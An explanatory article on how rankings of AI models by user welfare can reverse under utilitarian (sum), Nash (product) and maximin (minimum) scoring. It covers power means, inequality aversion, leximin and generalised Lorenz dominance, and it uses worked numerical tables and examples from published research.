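# How rankings of AI models reverse under utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare scoring

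## What does it mean to score an AI model by its users' welfare?

Welfare scoring ranks AI models by how well each one serves its users. An evaluator scores every user's outcome under every model, combines each model's scores into one number, and ranks the model with the highest number first. The methods for combining scores come from economics and from social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of how individual inputs (votes, judgments, welfare) turn into collective outputs. The utilitarian rule adds the users' scores, the Nash rule (named after the mathematician John Nash) multiplies them, and the maximin rule takes the lowest. Two evaluators who agree on every user's score can therefore publish opposite rankings because one added the scores and the other multiplied them. A reversal occurs when one rule ranks model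 A above model B and another ranks B above A on the same data.

### The outcome table

The data form an outcome table, with one row per model and one column per user. Each entry is a user score, and higher is better. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same structure to study how to train one language model on feedback from several parties. Each candidate policy, meaning a way for the model to respond to prompts, has a list of values, one for each party. A party can be one person or a stakeholder group for which several annotators answer, so a column need not stand for an individual.

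Their opening example shows why an evaluator would keep the whole table. Half the population gives three options A, B and C the values 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. If the evaluator pools everyone's pairwise comparisons, the three options look identical, because each wins as often as it loses. If the evaluator keeps each half's values separate, the table shows that B is the only option both halves value above 0.

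The simplest entry for the table is a rating, say from 1 to 10, that each user gives the model's answers. An entry can also record task success, either as 1 if the model got the user's task right and 0 if not, or as the share of that user's tasks it got right. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that average accuracy is already a welfare function on such a table, the utilitarian one with equal weights. A leaderboard that reports mean accuracy therefore already combines users in a particular way, whether or not its makers thought about it.

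Entries can also be predictions of approval. Zhong and colleagues estimate them from comparisons, assuming that the probability that a party prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these differences unchanged, so the researchers have to choose the constant by hand to make all values positive. Win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a user prefers the model to a rival, depend on which rivals are in the pool. Adding a weak rival raises the win rates of the models that beat it.

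A score can also account for the effort of using a tool. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model a user with *n* preferences about a piece of content. She answers *k* questions from the tool, which then guesses *B* of her preferences wrongly, and her score is *n* − *k* − *B*. With ten preferences, two questions and three wrong guesses, she scores 5. Because each question lowers the score, a tool that asks many can score below a less accurate one that asks none.

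Most users send a model many prompts, so scoring also requires deciding whether to average each user's scores before applying the welfare rule. Zhong and colleagues average each party's reward over prompts before combining parties, whereas Park and colleagues apply their welfare function to the actual outcomes. Suppose a model scores 10 for a user half the time and 2 the other half. Averaging first gives an entry of 6. Without averaging, the 10 and the 2 enter separately, and the pair gets a lower score than two sixes under the Nash and maximin rules. The examples below assume a single fixed score per user.

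### Adding, multiplying and taking the lowest

Write $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for one model's scores with its *n* users. The utilitarian, Nash and maximin scores are then

$$W_U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad W_N = \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad W_M = \min_i u_i .$$

For a model whose four users score 9, 8, 7 and 3, the utilitarian score is 9 + 8 + 7 + 3 = 27, the Nash score is 9 × 8 × 7 × 3 = 1512, and the maximin score is 3. Each score can be meaningfully compared only with the same type of score for another model.

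The three scores respond differently when one user gains a point. The sum rises from 27 to 28 whoever the user is. The product rises to 2016 if the user at 3 gains the point, but only to 1680 if the user at 9 does, because it responds to proportional change, and going from 3 to 4 is an increase of a third while going from 9 to 10 is an increase of a ninth. The minimum rises to 4 in the first case and stays at 3 in the second. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which defines all three scores for deals between negotiating language models, uses a smaller example to show that the product is higher when the same total is split more evenly. Both 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 equal 8, but 4 × 4 is more than 2 × 6.

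The product needs positive scores. Two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other scores are. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), which studies data privacy, starts with the sum partly because a zero has this effect on the product, and on the minimum too if no score is negative. The Nash score therefore depends on which outcome the evaluator calls zero.

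All three formulas also treat users alike, so swapping two users' columns doesn't change the scores. Zhong and colleagues call this equal weighting a normative choice, and Rosenfeld and Xu's general welfare function lets a planner choose the weights. An evaluator who cares more about some users could give them more weight here too.

Adding up welfare is the classical utilitarian procedure, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in game-theoretic situations, credits the sum to a 1955 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. It credits the product of payoffs to Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, and it subtracts the lowest payoff each player could get in the game from that player's payoff before multiplying. Maximin became prominent in economics largely through the philosopher John Rawls, whose 1971 difference principle concerns the position of the worst-off. According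 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, economists took some time to notice that Rawls meant the principle for primary goods (rights, opportunities, income and the like) and not for utilities. A maximin score over user ratings has the same form as his principle but applies it to ratings instead of primary goods.

### Totals and averages

Many papers report means where others report totals. If every model faces the same users, this choice does not affect the ranking, because a larger sum always gives a larger mean and a larger product always gives a larger geometric mean. With four users, a sum of 27 gives a mean of 6.75, and a product of 1512 gives a geometric mean of about 6.24.

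The ranking can change when the models have different numbers of users. Suppose model A has the four users above and model B has six users who all score 5. B has the higher total, 30 against 27, only because more people tried it, and its mean is lower, 5 against 6.75. The product makes the problem worse, with B reaching 15,625 against A's 1,512 although B's geometric mean is lower.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the product errs in the other direction and favors models with fewer users, because each additional factor below 1 shrinks it. A model with a success rate of 0.9 for each of ten users has a product of about 0.35, while a worse model with 0.8 for each of two users has 0.64. Averages remove this dependence on the number of users, but they don't correct for the possibility that one model had harder users than the other. When the two models share only some of their users, the safest comparison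 uses only the users both models served.

### One family with one parameter

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to a single family, the power means:

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \ \text{for } p \neq 0, \qquad M_0(u) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

At *p* = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean. At *p* = 0 the left-hand formula would require dividing by zero, so the definition has a second branch, which is the limit of that formula as *p* approaches 0. For *p* close to 0, $u^p$ is close to $1 + p\ln u$, so the average of the powers is about 1 plus *p* times the average logarithm. Raising that to the power 1/*p* gives a value that approaches the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean.

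For the other limit, as $p \to -\infty$, we factor the lowest score *m* out of the bracket, which leaves the ratios $u_i/m$ raised to the power *p*. Terms with a ratio above 1 tend to 0, while those with a ratio of 1 stay at 1. The bracket therefore tends to the share of users with the lowest score. Its 1/*p*-th power tends to 1, so the whole expression tends to *m*.

The example model's power mean falls from 6.75 at *p* = 1 to 6.24 at 0, 5.62 at −1, 3.94 at −5 and 3.22 at −20, and it approaches 3 as *p* decreases further.

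*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains why welfare functions come from the part of the family with *p* at or below 1. For *p* below 1, moving some welfare from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises the score. Moving one point from the user at 9 to the user at 3 leaves the four users at 8, 8, 7 and 4. The sum is still 27, but the product rises from 1512 to 1792. The minimum also rises, from 3 to 4, but not every such transfer raises it. If the point goes to the user at 7 instead, the product rises to 1536 and the minimum stays at 3.

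A power mean with an exponent above 1 favours concentrating welfare in fewer users, and as the exponent tends to infinity, the mean approaches the best-off user's score. Armstrong and Mattei (2026) include this limit in their study of voting rules, *Optimal Voting*, but remark that it largely represents unfairness. Exponents above 1 are appropriate when the table holds losses, such as error rates, because the evaluator then minimises the mean and the highest loss belongs to the worst-off user.

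Economists describe the same family using an inequality aversion parameter, usually written *ε*, which Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. It relates to the power mean by *p* = 1 − *ε*. *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion* (Creedy, 2019) explains the idea behind it, the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level that would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. At *ε* = 1, the scores 9, 8, 7 and 3 are worth the same as four scores of 6.24. An evaluator with that aversion would give up about 7.6 per cent of the mean for equality, and this percentage is Atkinson's index of inequality.

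*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) rearranges the relation to express power-mean welfare as the mean multiplied by one minus the index. Each of the three scores is then the mean of 6.75 less a discount for inequality. The discount is zero for the utilitarian score, 7.6 per cent for the Nash score in its geometric-mean form, and 55.6 per cent for maximin.

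The size of the discount depends on where in the distribution the inequality lies, so changing the inequality aversion *ε* can change how distributions rank. In a table in Atkinson's paper, the ranking of countries by inequality shifted as *ε* rose. Creedy gives an example with eight incomes from 5 to 1000. Cutting the lowest from 5 to 4 while raising the next from 10 to 15 lowers measured inequality when *ε* is below about 1.55 and raises it when *ε* is higher.

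Papers define this parameter differently, so comparing them requires checking whether a higher value means more or less concern for the worst-off. Zhong and colleagues, like Armstrong and Mattei, use the exponent itself, which falls as that concern grows. Park and colleagues use an aversion parameter, which rises with it.

| Source | Symbol | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mattei | *p* | 1 | 0 | falling without limit |
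| Zhong and colleagues | *α* | 1 | 0 | falling without limit |
| Creedy, following Atkinson | *ε* | 0 | 1 | rising without limit |
| Park and colleagues | *γ* | 0 | 1 | rising without limit |

The values 0 and 1 swap meanings between papers, so "we set the parameter to 1" can describe a plain average in one and a geometric mean in another. The parameter's name does not help much. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls the exponent the "inequality aversion parameter", even though a lower value means more aversion.

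### When the lowest scores tie

Maximin can tie two models even when one is better for some users and worse for none, a defect that the other two functions lack when all scores are positive. Suppose four users' welfare scores are 10, 10, 10 and 1 under one model, and 5, 5, 5 and 1 under another. Both models have a maximin score of 1, although three users do much better under the first and nobody does worse. The first model scores higher on both the utilitarian sum (31 to 16) and the Nash product (1000 to 125).

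Leximin is the usual way to break ties under maximin. It sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest and compares them place by place until they differ, and the model with the higher score at that place wins. For example, (1, 10, 10, 10) beats (1, 5, 5, 5) because its second-lowest score is 10 rather than 5. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) adopts leximin, arguing that Rawls's argument plausibly extends to it and that it measures fairness with more nuance than maximin. Leximin and maximin rank two models the same way whenever their lowest scores differ.

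The tie arises only in the limit. At any finite *p*, the power mean ranks the first of these models higher, and for a finite table, some low enough *p* always reproduces the leximin order exactly. But no single formula does this for every table, because on a continuous scale, one number per model cannot represent the whole leximin order.

Ties of this kind are common in practice because many evaluations use coarse scales. With one-to-five-star ratings and several hundred users, nearly every model will get one star from someone, so maximin ties nearly all of them. In the extreme case of pass-or-fail entries, every model that fails at least one user has a maximin score of 0. Leximin separates these models by how many users they failed, which for a fixed set of users gives the same ranking as average accuracy.

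## How can one table of user outcomes produce three different winners?

This example compares three hypothetical models, using invented scores from 1 to 10 for the same four users. Model A scores 10 for three users and 1 for the fourth. Model B is the model whose users score 9, 8, 7 and 3. Model C gives all four users the same middling score.

| Model | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
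|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | **31** | 1000 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 27 | **1512** | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 625 | **5** |

Ranking the models by the sum of user outcomes (utilitarian) gives A, B, C from best to worst. Ranking by the product (Nash) gives B, A, C, and ranking by the minimum (maximin) gives C, B, A. The utilitarian and maximin rankings put every pair of models in opposite order.

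### Which users decide each ranking

The table below shows why the rankings disagree by listing how each user's outcome changes when B replaces A.

| User | Score under A | Score under B | Difference | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | −2 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | −3 | 0.7 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | +2 | 3 | +1.10 |
| All four | | | −4 | 1.512 | +0.41 |

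From A to B, users 1 to 3 lose six points between them and user 4 gains two, so A has the higher sum. The product depends on the ratios between scores. Those for users 1 to 3 multiply to 0.504, which roughly halves the product, but user 4's score triples, so B's product is 1.512 times A's. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so each entry in the last column is one user's contribution to the Nash comparison. User 4's contribution outweighs the other three combined. User 4 also has the lowest score under both models, 1 under A and 3 under B, so B has the higher minimum.

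When C replaces B, user 4 again gains two points, but going from 3 to 5 multiplies the product by only 1.67. The other users drop from 9, 8 and 7 to 5, which cuts the product to about a quarter. C's product is therefore 41 per cent of B's, so C ranks below B even though the same two-point gain for user 4 was enough to put B above A. C's product is also only five eighths of A's, because user 4's score is five times higher but the other three scores are halved.

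For users 1 to 3, the sum (30, 24, 15), the product (1000, 504, 125) and the minimum (10, 7, 5) all rank the models A, B, C. For user 4 alone, all three functions rank them C, B, A. The functions differ in this example only in how they weigh user 4's gains against the other users' losses.

The Nash result also depends on user 4 far more than on anyone else. If A's score for user 4 rose from 1 to 1.52, A would have the highest product. Raising A's score for user 1 could not have the same effect, because the score would have to exceed 15 and the scale stops at 10.

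### How the order changes as *p* falls

Lowering the power mean's exponent *p* from 1 turns the utilitarian order into the maximin order by swapping one neighbouring pair at a time.

| Range of *p* | Order | Example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.29 | A, B, C | *p* = 1 | 7.75 | 6.75 | 5 |
| 0.29 to −0.22 | B, A, C | *p* = 0 | 5.62 | 6.24 | 5 |
| −0.22 to −2.01 | B, C, A | *p* = −1 | 3.08 | 5.62 | 5 |
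| below −2.01 | C, B, A | *p* = −5 | 1.32 | 3.94 | 5 |

To find where B passes A, set the averages of the powers equal and drop the common division by four:

$$3 \cdot 10^{p} + 1 = 9^{p} + 8^{p} + 7^{p} + 3^{p}.$$

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.29. The equation also holds at *p* = 0, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. But the models do not tie there, because B has the higher geometric mean. When *p* is negative, the model with the smaller sum of powers has the larger power mean.

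In the other two swaps, C overtakes A at *p* ≈ −0.22 and B at *p* ≈ −2.01. C's power mean is 5 at every *p* because all its scores are 5. Lowering *p* lowers the power mean of any model with unequal scores, such as A or B, so C passes each of them when its power mean drops below 5. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same property in its work on training one policy for several stakeholders. In terms of the inequality aversion *ε* = 1 − *p*, the three swaps happen at about 0.71, 1.22 and 3.01.

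Reversing an order of three models takes three swaps because every pair has to change places. One of the intermediate orders, B, C, A, does not appear under the sum, the product or the minimum. An evaluator who computes only these three sees C move from last place under Nash to first under maximin, but cannot tell that C passes A long before it passes B. The harmonic mean, which is the power mean at *p* = −1, would show this.

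Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in *p* can lead to dramatically different policies. In the example, the winner changes near *p* = 0.29. At *p* = 0.30, A leads B by 6.41 to 6.40, and at *p* = 0.28, B leads A by 6.39 to 6.37. Few evaluators could give a reason for choosing one of these exponents over the other. The welfare scores barely differ, yet user 4 gets a 1 from the winning model in one case and a 3 in the other. The exact crossing points also depend on the scale, because adding a constant to every user's score would move them.

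### Is the Nash winner always a compromise?

In the four-user example, the Nash winner, B, looks like a compromise because it comes second by both the sum and the minimum. Researchers usually present the Nash score this way. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) reports that it is often considered an equitable compromise between the egalitarian (maximin) and utilitarian solutions, and *On Optimal Tradeoffs between EFX and Nash Welfare* (2023) reports that the literature often describes it as interpolating between the two. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) gives the usual reason, which is that the Nash exponent lies between the other two.

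That reasoning is correct about the values of the three functions, but not about the rankings they produce. Here is a second invented table, with three users and two models.

| Model | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 20 | **24** | 80 | **2** |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | **100** | 1 |

X wins by the sum and the minimum, but Y wins by the product. The Nash ranking therefore doesn't always lie between the utilitarian and maximin rankings, since those two agree here and any ranking between them would also put X first.

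A different user's score determines the result of each comparison. X has the higher sum because, when Y replaces it, user 3 loses ten points and user 2 gains only eight. X also has the higher minimum, since user 1 drops from 2 to 1 under Y. Y has the higher product because user 2's score goes up fivefold while users 1 and 3 each lose half of theirs, and ½ × 5 × ½ = 1.25. User 1's loss of one point lowers the Nash score as much as user 3's loss of ten, because each loss halves that user's score.

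On the same scale, the maximin, Nash and utilitarian scores are the minimum, geometric mean and mean of user outcomes. A model's geometric mean must lie between its minimum and its mean. But rankings depend on the gap between models, and the gap in geometric means need not lie between the other two gaps. X has a minimum of 2, a geometric mean of 4.31 and a mean of 8, while Y has 1, 4.64 and 7. X therefore leads by 1 on both the minimum and the mean but trails by 0.33 on the geometric mean. This happens because the geometric mean is 38 per cent of the way from the minimum to the mean for X, and 61 per cent of the way for Y.

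A score that always fell at the same point between a model's minimum and its mean could not rank Y first. If an evaluator scored each model by half its mean plus half its minimum, X would get 5 and Y would get 4. X leads by 1 on both measures, so any other fixed weights that add up to 1 would also leave it ahead by exactly 1. A fixed mixture like this is what people usually mean by a compromise, because it can never contradict the mean and the minimum when they agree, whereas the Nash score can.

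The example needs at least three users. With two users, if a model's scores have sum *s* and minimum *m*, their product is *m*(*s* − *m*). The product increases with *s*, and also with *m*, because the smaller of two scores is at most half their sum. A model with a higher sum and a higher minimum therefore also has a higher product.

As *p* falls from 1, X leads Y until *p* ≈ 0.53, Y leads from there to *p* ≈ −0.53, and X leads again below that. The two crossings are symmetric around zero because Y's scores are 20 divided by each of X's, and the power mean of a set of reciprocals at *p* is the reciprocal of the original set's power mean at −*p*. An evaluator who grows steadily more averse to inequality may therefore switch from one model to another and later switch back.

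Park and colleagues also found that the best choice can shift one way and then back as inequality aversion rises, in their model of how many questions an AI tool should ask before it produces something. In one setting, each user has 25 preferences, belongs to one of two equally large groups with opposite tastes, and departs from the group's taste on each preference with probability 0.1. The number of questions that maximises welfare is 4 at an inequality aversion of 2, 6 at an aversion of 5, and 2 at an aversion of 10. These aversion levels correspond to *p* = −1, −4 and −9, which all lie between Nash and maximin.

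### Published choices under all three functions

The invented tables have a close counterpart in research on where to build a public facility. In *Nash Welfare and Facility Location*, Lam, Aziz and Walsh (2023) consider a street that runs from 0 to 1, where a resident's utility is 1 minus the distance to the facility. Their results cover the case where one resident lives at 1 and all the others live at 0. With four residents, the sum of utilities is highest when the facility is at 0, the product when it is at ¼, and the minimum when it is at ½.

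| Location | Residents 1 to 3 | Resident 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | **0.105** | 0.25 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0625 | **0.5** |

Multiplied by ten, the utilities at location ½ equal C's scores, and those at location 0 equal A's except that resident 4 gets 0 where user 4 got 1. That 0 makes the Nash product zero, so location 0 ranks last under Nash scoring, while A ranked second. The facility example is stronger than the invented one in one respect, because each location is the best of all points on the street under its own welfare rule, rather than the best of three options chosen as an illustration.

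Lam and colleagues also give an example in which the Nash location does not lie between the utilitarian and maximin ones. Three residents live at 0, three at 0.5 and one at 1. Both the sum and the minimum are highest with the facility at 0.5, but the product is highest at about 0.446. Shifting the facility from 0.5 to 0.446 moves it 0.054 closer to three residents and 0.054 further from the other four, so the sum falls, and the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.446. The product still rises, from 0.0625 to 0.0642, because the three residents who gain start from a utility of 0.5 and gain about 11 per cent each, while three of the four who lose start from 1 and lose only about 5 per cent each. X and Y show the same pattern on a larger scale. The researchers include the example to show that one of their proofs cannot assume that the Nash location always lies between the other two.

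They still call Nash welfare a compromise, and their theorems support a weaker version of that claim. On any such street, the Nash location achieves at least half of the highest possible sum. With *n* residents, it also gives the worst-off resident at least 2/*n* of the highest possible minimum. The location with the highest sum doesn't guarantee the worst-off resident anything, and location 0 above leaves one with nothing. So in this setting the Nash choice never does disastrously by either standard, though it can do worse than a rival by both. The bounds apply only to facilities on a line, not to a table of AI models, where the available options can be any list of scores.

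*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) compares the three welfare functions using a health information programme for mothers. ARMMAN, the Indian non-profit that runs it, can phone only a limited number of mothers each week. A language model is asked to favour two groups, such as older mothers and those on low incomes, and writes 20 candidate reward functions, pieces of code that determine which mothers get priority. The system scores each candidate for each group, then selects one by the sum, the product or the minimum of the two scores. In one plotted example, the sum selects a candidate that helps one group much more than the other, and the minimum selects a more balanced one.

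Verma and colleagues' averages over 180 simulated cases don't seem to fit their claim that the Nash function strikes a balance between the other two. The table shows how much outcomes changed from the default way of allocating calls, both for the two groups in total and for whichever group did worse.

| Function used to select | Summed change | Change for the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 28.9% | −2.3% |
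| Nash | 28.3% | −4.1% |
| Maximin | 16.4% | −1.2% |

The Nash selections did slightly worse than the utilitarian ones on both measures. The example of X and Y cannot explain this, because each candidate here has only two scores. If all the scores are positive, the candidate with the highest product cannot have a lower minimum than the candidate with the highest sum, as shown above for two users. A likelier explanation is that the researchers selected candidates with one set of scores and evaluated them with another, to be fair to the methods they were comparing against. The selection scores also measure change from the default, so they can be negative, which makes the product unreliable. Chance may also explain the result, since the gap of 1.8 points for the worse-off group comes with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2. In the cases built partly on ARMMAN's own data, that gap almost disappears,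 with gains of 2.2 per cent under the utilitarian function and 2.1 per cent under each of the others.

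## Which patterns of outcomes cause a reversal, and which rule one out?

Two models can swap places only if each gives at least one user a higher score than the other does. If one model scores at least as high as its rival for every user, and higher for at least one, then its sum is higher, its product is higher provided all scores are positive, and its minimum is at least as high. Maximin may tie the two models, but none of the three functions ranks the rival higher.

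A model that scores at least as high as its rival for every user can't lose under any of the three functions, but with hundreds of users, a single exception breaks this condition. A weaker condition also rules out a reversal, because the functions don't depend on which user gets which score. It is enough that, when each model's scores are sorted from lowest to highest, one model is ahead at every place. For example, if an old model gives four users 6, 6, 6 and 1, and a new one gives them 2, 8, 8 and 8, the sorted scores are (1, 6, 6, 6) and (2, 8, 8, 8). The new model wins by the sum (26 to 19), the product (1024 to 216) and the minimum (2 to 1). But the first user drops from 6 to 2, so agreement among the three functions does not mean that every user gained.

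### Generalised Lorenz dominance

A still weaker condition compares running totals of the sorted scores, starting from the bottom: the worst-off user's score, then the total for the two worst-off users, and so on up to the total for everyone. One model has generalised Lorenz dominance over another if each of its running totals is at least as high. *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics* (Le Breton, 1991) attributes the name to the economist Anthony Shorrocks.

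The lowest score is the first running total and the sum is the last, so dominance settles the maximin and utilitarian comparisons by definition. It also settles the Nash comparison, which is less obvious because the product is not a running total. This follows from a theorem that Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, set out in detail. Write $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$ for one model's sorted scores and $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$ for the other's. Then

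$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{(i)} \ge \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_{(i)} \ \text{ for every } k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(u_i) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(v_i) \ \text{ for every increasing concave } g.$$

A function *g* is concave if an extra point adds at least as much for a worse-off user as for a better-off one. Choosing $g(t) = t$ gives the utilitarian score, and $g(t) = \ln t$ gives the logarithm of the Nash score. The other power means come from $t^p$ when *p* is between 0 and 1, and from $-t^p$ when *p* is negative. A dominating model therefore scores at least as high as its rival at every $p \le 1$.

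Economists usually credit the theorem to Shorrocks's 1983 paper on ranking income distributions. Trannoy and Weymark point out that Shorrocks did not state it explicitly, although it follows from his results, and that Tomić had proved the version for a fixed population in 1949. They also suggest interpreting it in terms of a group of people who all accept that welfare is a sum of this kind but disagree about which *g* to use. Dominance identifies the comparisons on which the whole group agrees.

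The theorem also covers models with different numbers of users, if the evaluator compares averages and repeats each model's list of scores until the lists are the same length. Suppose one model's two users have scores of 4 and 8, and another model's three users have scores of 3, 6 and 9. Repeating the first list three times and the second twice gives six scores each. The running totals are then 4, 8, 12, 20, 28 and 36 for the first model and 3, 6, 12, 18, 27 and 36 for the second, so the first model dominates.

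### Why dominance settles the product

The proof rests on the Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Le Breton defines a Pigou-Dalton transfer as moving some amount from one person to a worse-off person, where the amount is smaller than the gap between them. The principle holds that such a transfer should not make the outcome worse. If the worse-off user has *x*, the better-off user has *y* and the transfer is *t*, the product of the two scores changes by

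$$(x+t)(y-t) - xy = t\,(y - x - t),$$

which is positive exactly when *t* is smaller than the gap. The sum stays the same, and the minimum either rises or stays the same.

Raising one score and then making Pigou-Dalton transfers can turn a model's scores into those of any model that dominates it. For example, model B from the earlier example has sorted scores of 3, 7, 8 and 9, and a new model D has 5, 7, 7 and 9. D's third-lowest score is lower than B's, but D still dominates B because its running totals are all higher, at 5, 12, 19 and 28 against 3, 10, 18 and 27.

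| Step | Sorted scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with B | 3, 7, 8, 9 | 27 | 1512 | 3 |
| Raise the best-off user from 9 to 10 | 3, 7, 8, 10 | 28 | 1680 | 3 |
| Move one point from the user at 8 to the user at 3 | 4, 7, 7, 10 | 28 | 1960 | 4 |
| Move one point from the user at 10 to the user at 4 | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 28 | 2205 | 5 |

The general argument has the same two parts. The first adds the whole difference between the two models' sums to the best-off user's outcome under the dominated model. This changes only the last running total, so the sums now match and the dominating model's running totals are all still at least as high. The second part uses a 1934 result by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, which guarantees that a finite number of Pigou-Dalton transfers produces the dominating model's outcomes. No step lowers the sum, the product or the minimum.

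The theorem's other direction is easier to prove. Suppose the first model's total for its *k* worst-off users is lower than the second model's. Let *c* be the second model's *k*-th lowest score, and cap every score at *c*. The second model's capped scores then add up to its total for the *k* worst-off users plus *c* for each of the rest. The first model's add up to less, because its *k* worst-off users contribute less and each of the others contributes at most *c*. Capping at *c* is a concave function, so at least one function in the family ranks the second model higher.

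### Equality that helps nobody

The ordinary Lorenz curve, which economists use to measure inequality, tracks each group's share of the total instead of the running totals, so it can favour a change that leaves nobody better off. *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions* (Bellù and Liberati, 2005), a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the example of five incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, with the highest then cut to 13. The cut raises the poorest person's share from 6.7 to 7.0 per cent and moves the whole ordinary curve towards equality. The running totals stay the same for the four poorest people but fall from 45 to 43 for all five, so the original distribution dominates the more equal one.

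An evaluator who penalises unequal scores directly can mistakenly choose a model that is worse for every user. Suppose the evaluator ranks models by the mean minus twice the standard deviation. A model that gives two users 5 each scores 5, while one that gives them 6 and 9 scores 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. The evaluator would choose the first model, although the second is better for both users.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, found the same flaw in methods for recommender systems. They show that when people are recommended to each other, as in dating or friend recommendation, aiming for equal satisfaction can lower every user's welfare. Their alternative treats a set of recommendations as fair only if no other feasible set dominates it. They prove that maximising a sum of concave functions, such as a power mean with *p* below 1, always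 meets this standard. Sum, product and minimum can therefore disagree about trade-offs between users, but none ever ranks a dominated model strictly first.

### When the running totals cross

Dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked, but in some problems one option dominates all the others. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) studies randomised rankings of people under group-fairness constraints, and shows that when those constraints only set upper limits, the maximin choice dominates every alternative. That choice therefore also maximises the Nash score. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (2026) notes that such an option need not exist in general. An evaluator comparing finished AI models has no reason to expect one.

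Models A, B and C from the four-user example illustrate the usual situation.

| Model | Worst-off user | Two worst-off | Three worst-off | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

B is ahead of A for the worst-off user but behind from the second column on. C is ahead of both in the first column, ties with B in the second, and is behind both in the last. Every pair has to cross because its order under one of the three functions is reversed under another.

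A reversal can happen only if the two models' running totals cross, but crossing doesn't guarantee one. Suppose one model gives three users 2, 2 and 20, and another gives them 1, 6 and 6. Adding from the worst-off user up, the running totals are 2, 4 and 24 for the first model and 1, 7 and 13 for the second, so they cross twice. The first model still wins by the sum (24 to 13), the product (80 to 36) and the minimum (2 to 1), as well as by every power mean in between.

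By the theorem, some concave function must rank these two models the other way. Capping scores at 6 does this, because the first model then totals 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 and the second totals 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. This cap would suit an evaluator who thinks a user at 6 has everything they need from the tool. When totals cross, an evaluator can therefore conclude that some reasonable function would change the order, but not that the sum, the product or the minimum would.

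Bellù and Liberati's module has a milder case. In it, a policy takes the same five incomes and moves one unit from the middle person to the poorest and one unit from the second-richest to the richest, which gives 4, 6, 8, 11 and 16. The totals cross, because the poorest person now has 4 instead of 3 but the four poorest together have 29 instead of 30. The sum is unchanged, while the product rises from 29,160 to 33,792 and the minimum also rises, so there is no reversal among the three functions.

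### Why Nash can dissent only with three or more users

With only two users, the Nash score cannot contradict the sum and the minimum when those two rank the models the same way. The only running totals are the lower score and the sum, so a model that is ahead on both dominates and has the higher product.

In two-party bargaining, a related result places the Nash outcome between the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. Rachmilevitch, in a 2023 paper, traces this result to the economist Lloyd Shapley, whose 1969 work implies it. The standard bargaining problem has two parties, which may be one reason Nash is so often described as a compromise.

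Adding a third user introduces a running total, that of the two worst-off users, which neither the sum nor the minimum determines. For X, with scores 2, 2 and 20, the running totals are 2, 4 and 24. For Y, with scores 1, 10 and 10, they are 1, 11 and 21. X has the higher minimum and the higher sum, but its two worst-off users total only 4, compared with 11 for Y. When the other two functions agree, Nash can reverse their ranking only if the model they favor has a lower running total somewhere in the middle. Typically, that model serves its worst-off user slightly better and its best-off users much better, but serves the people in between poorly.

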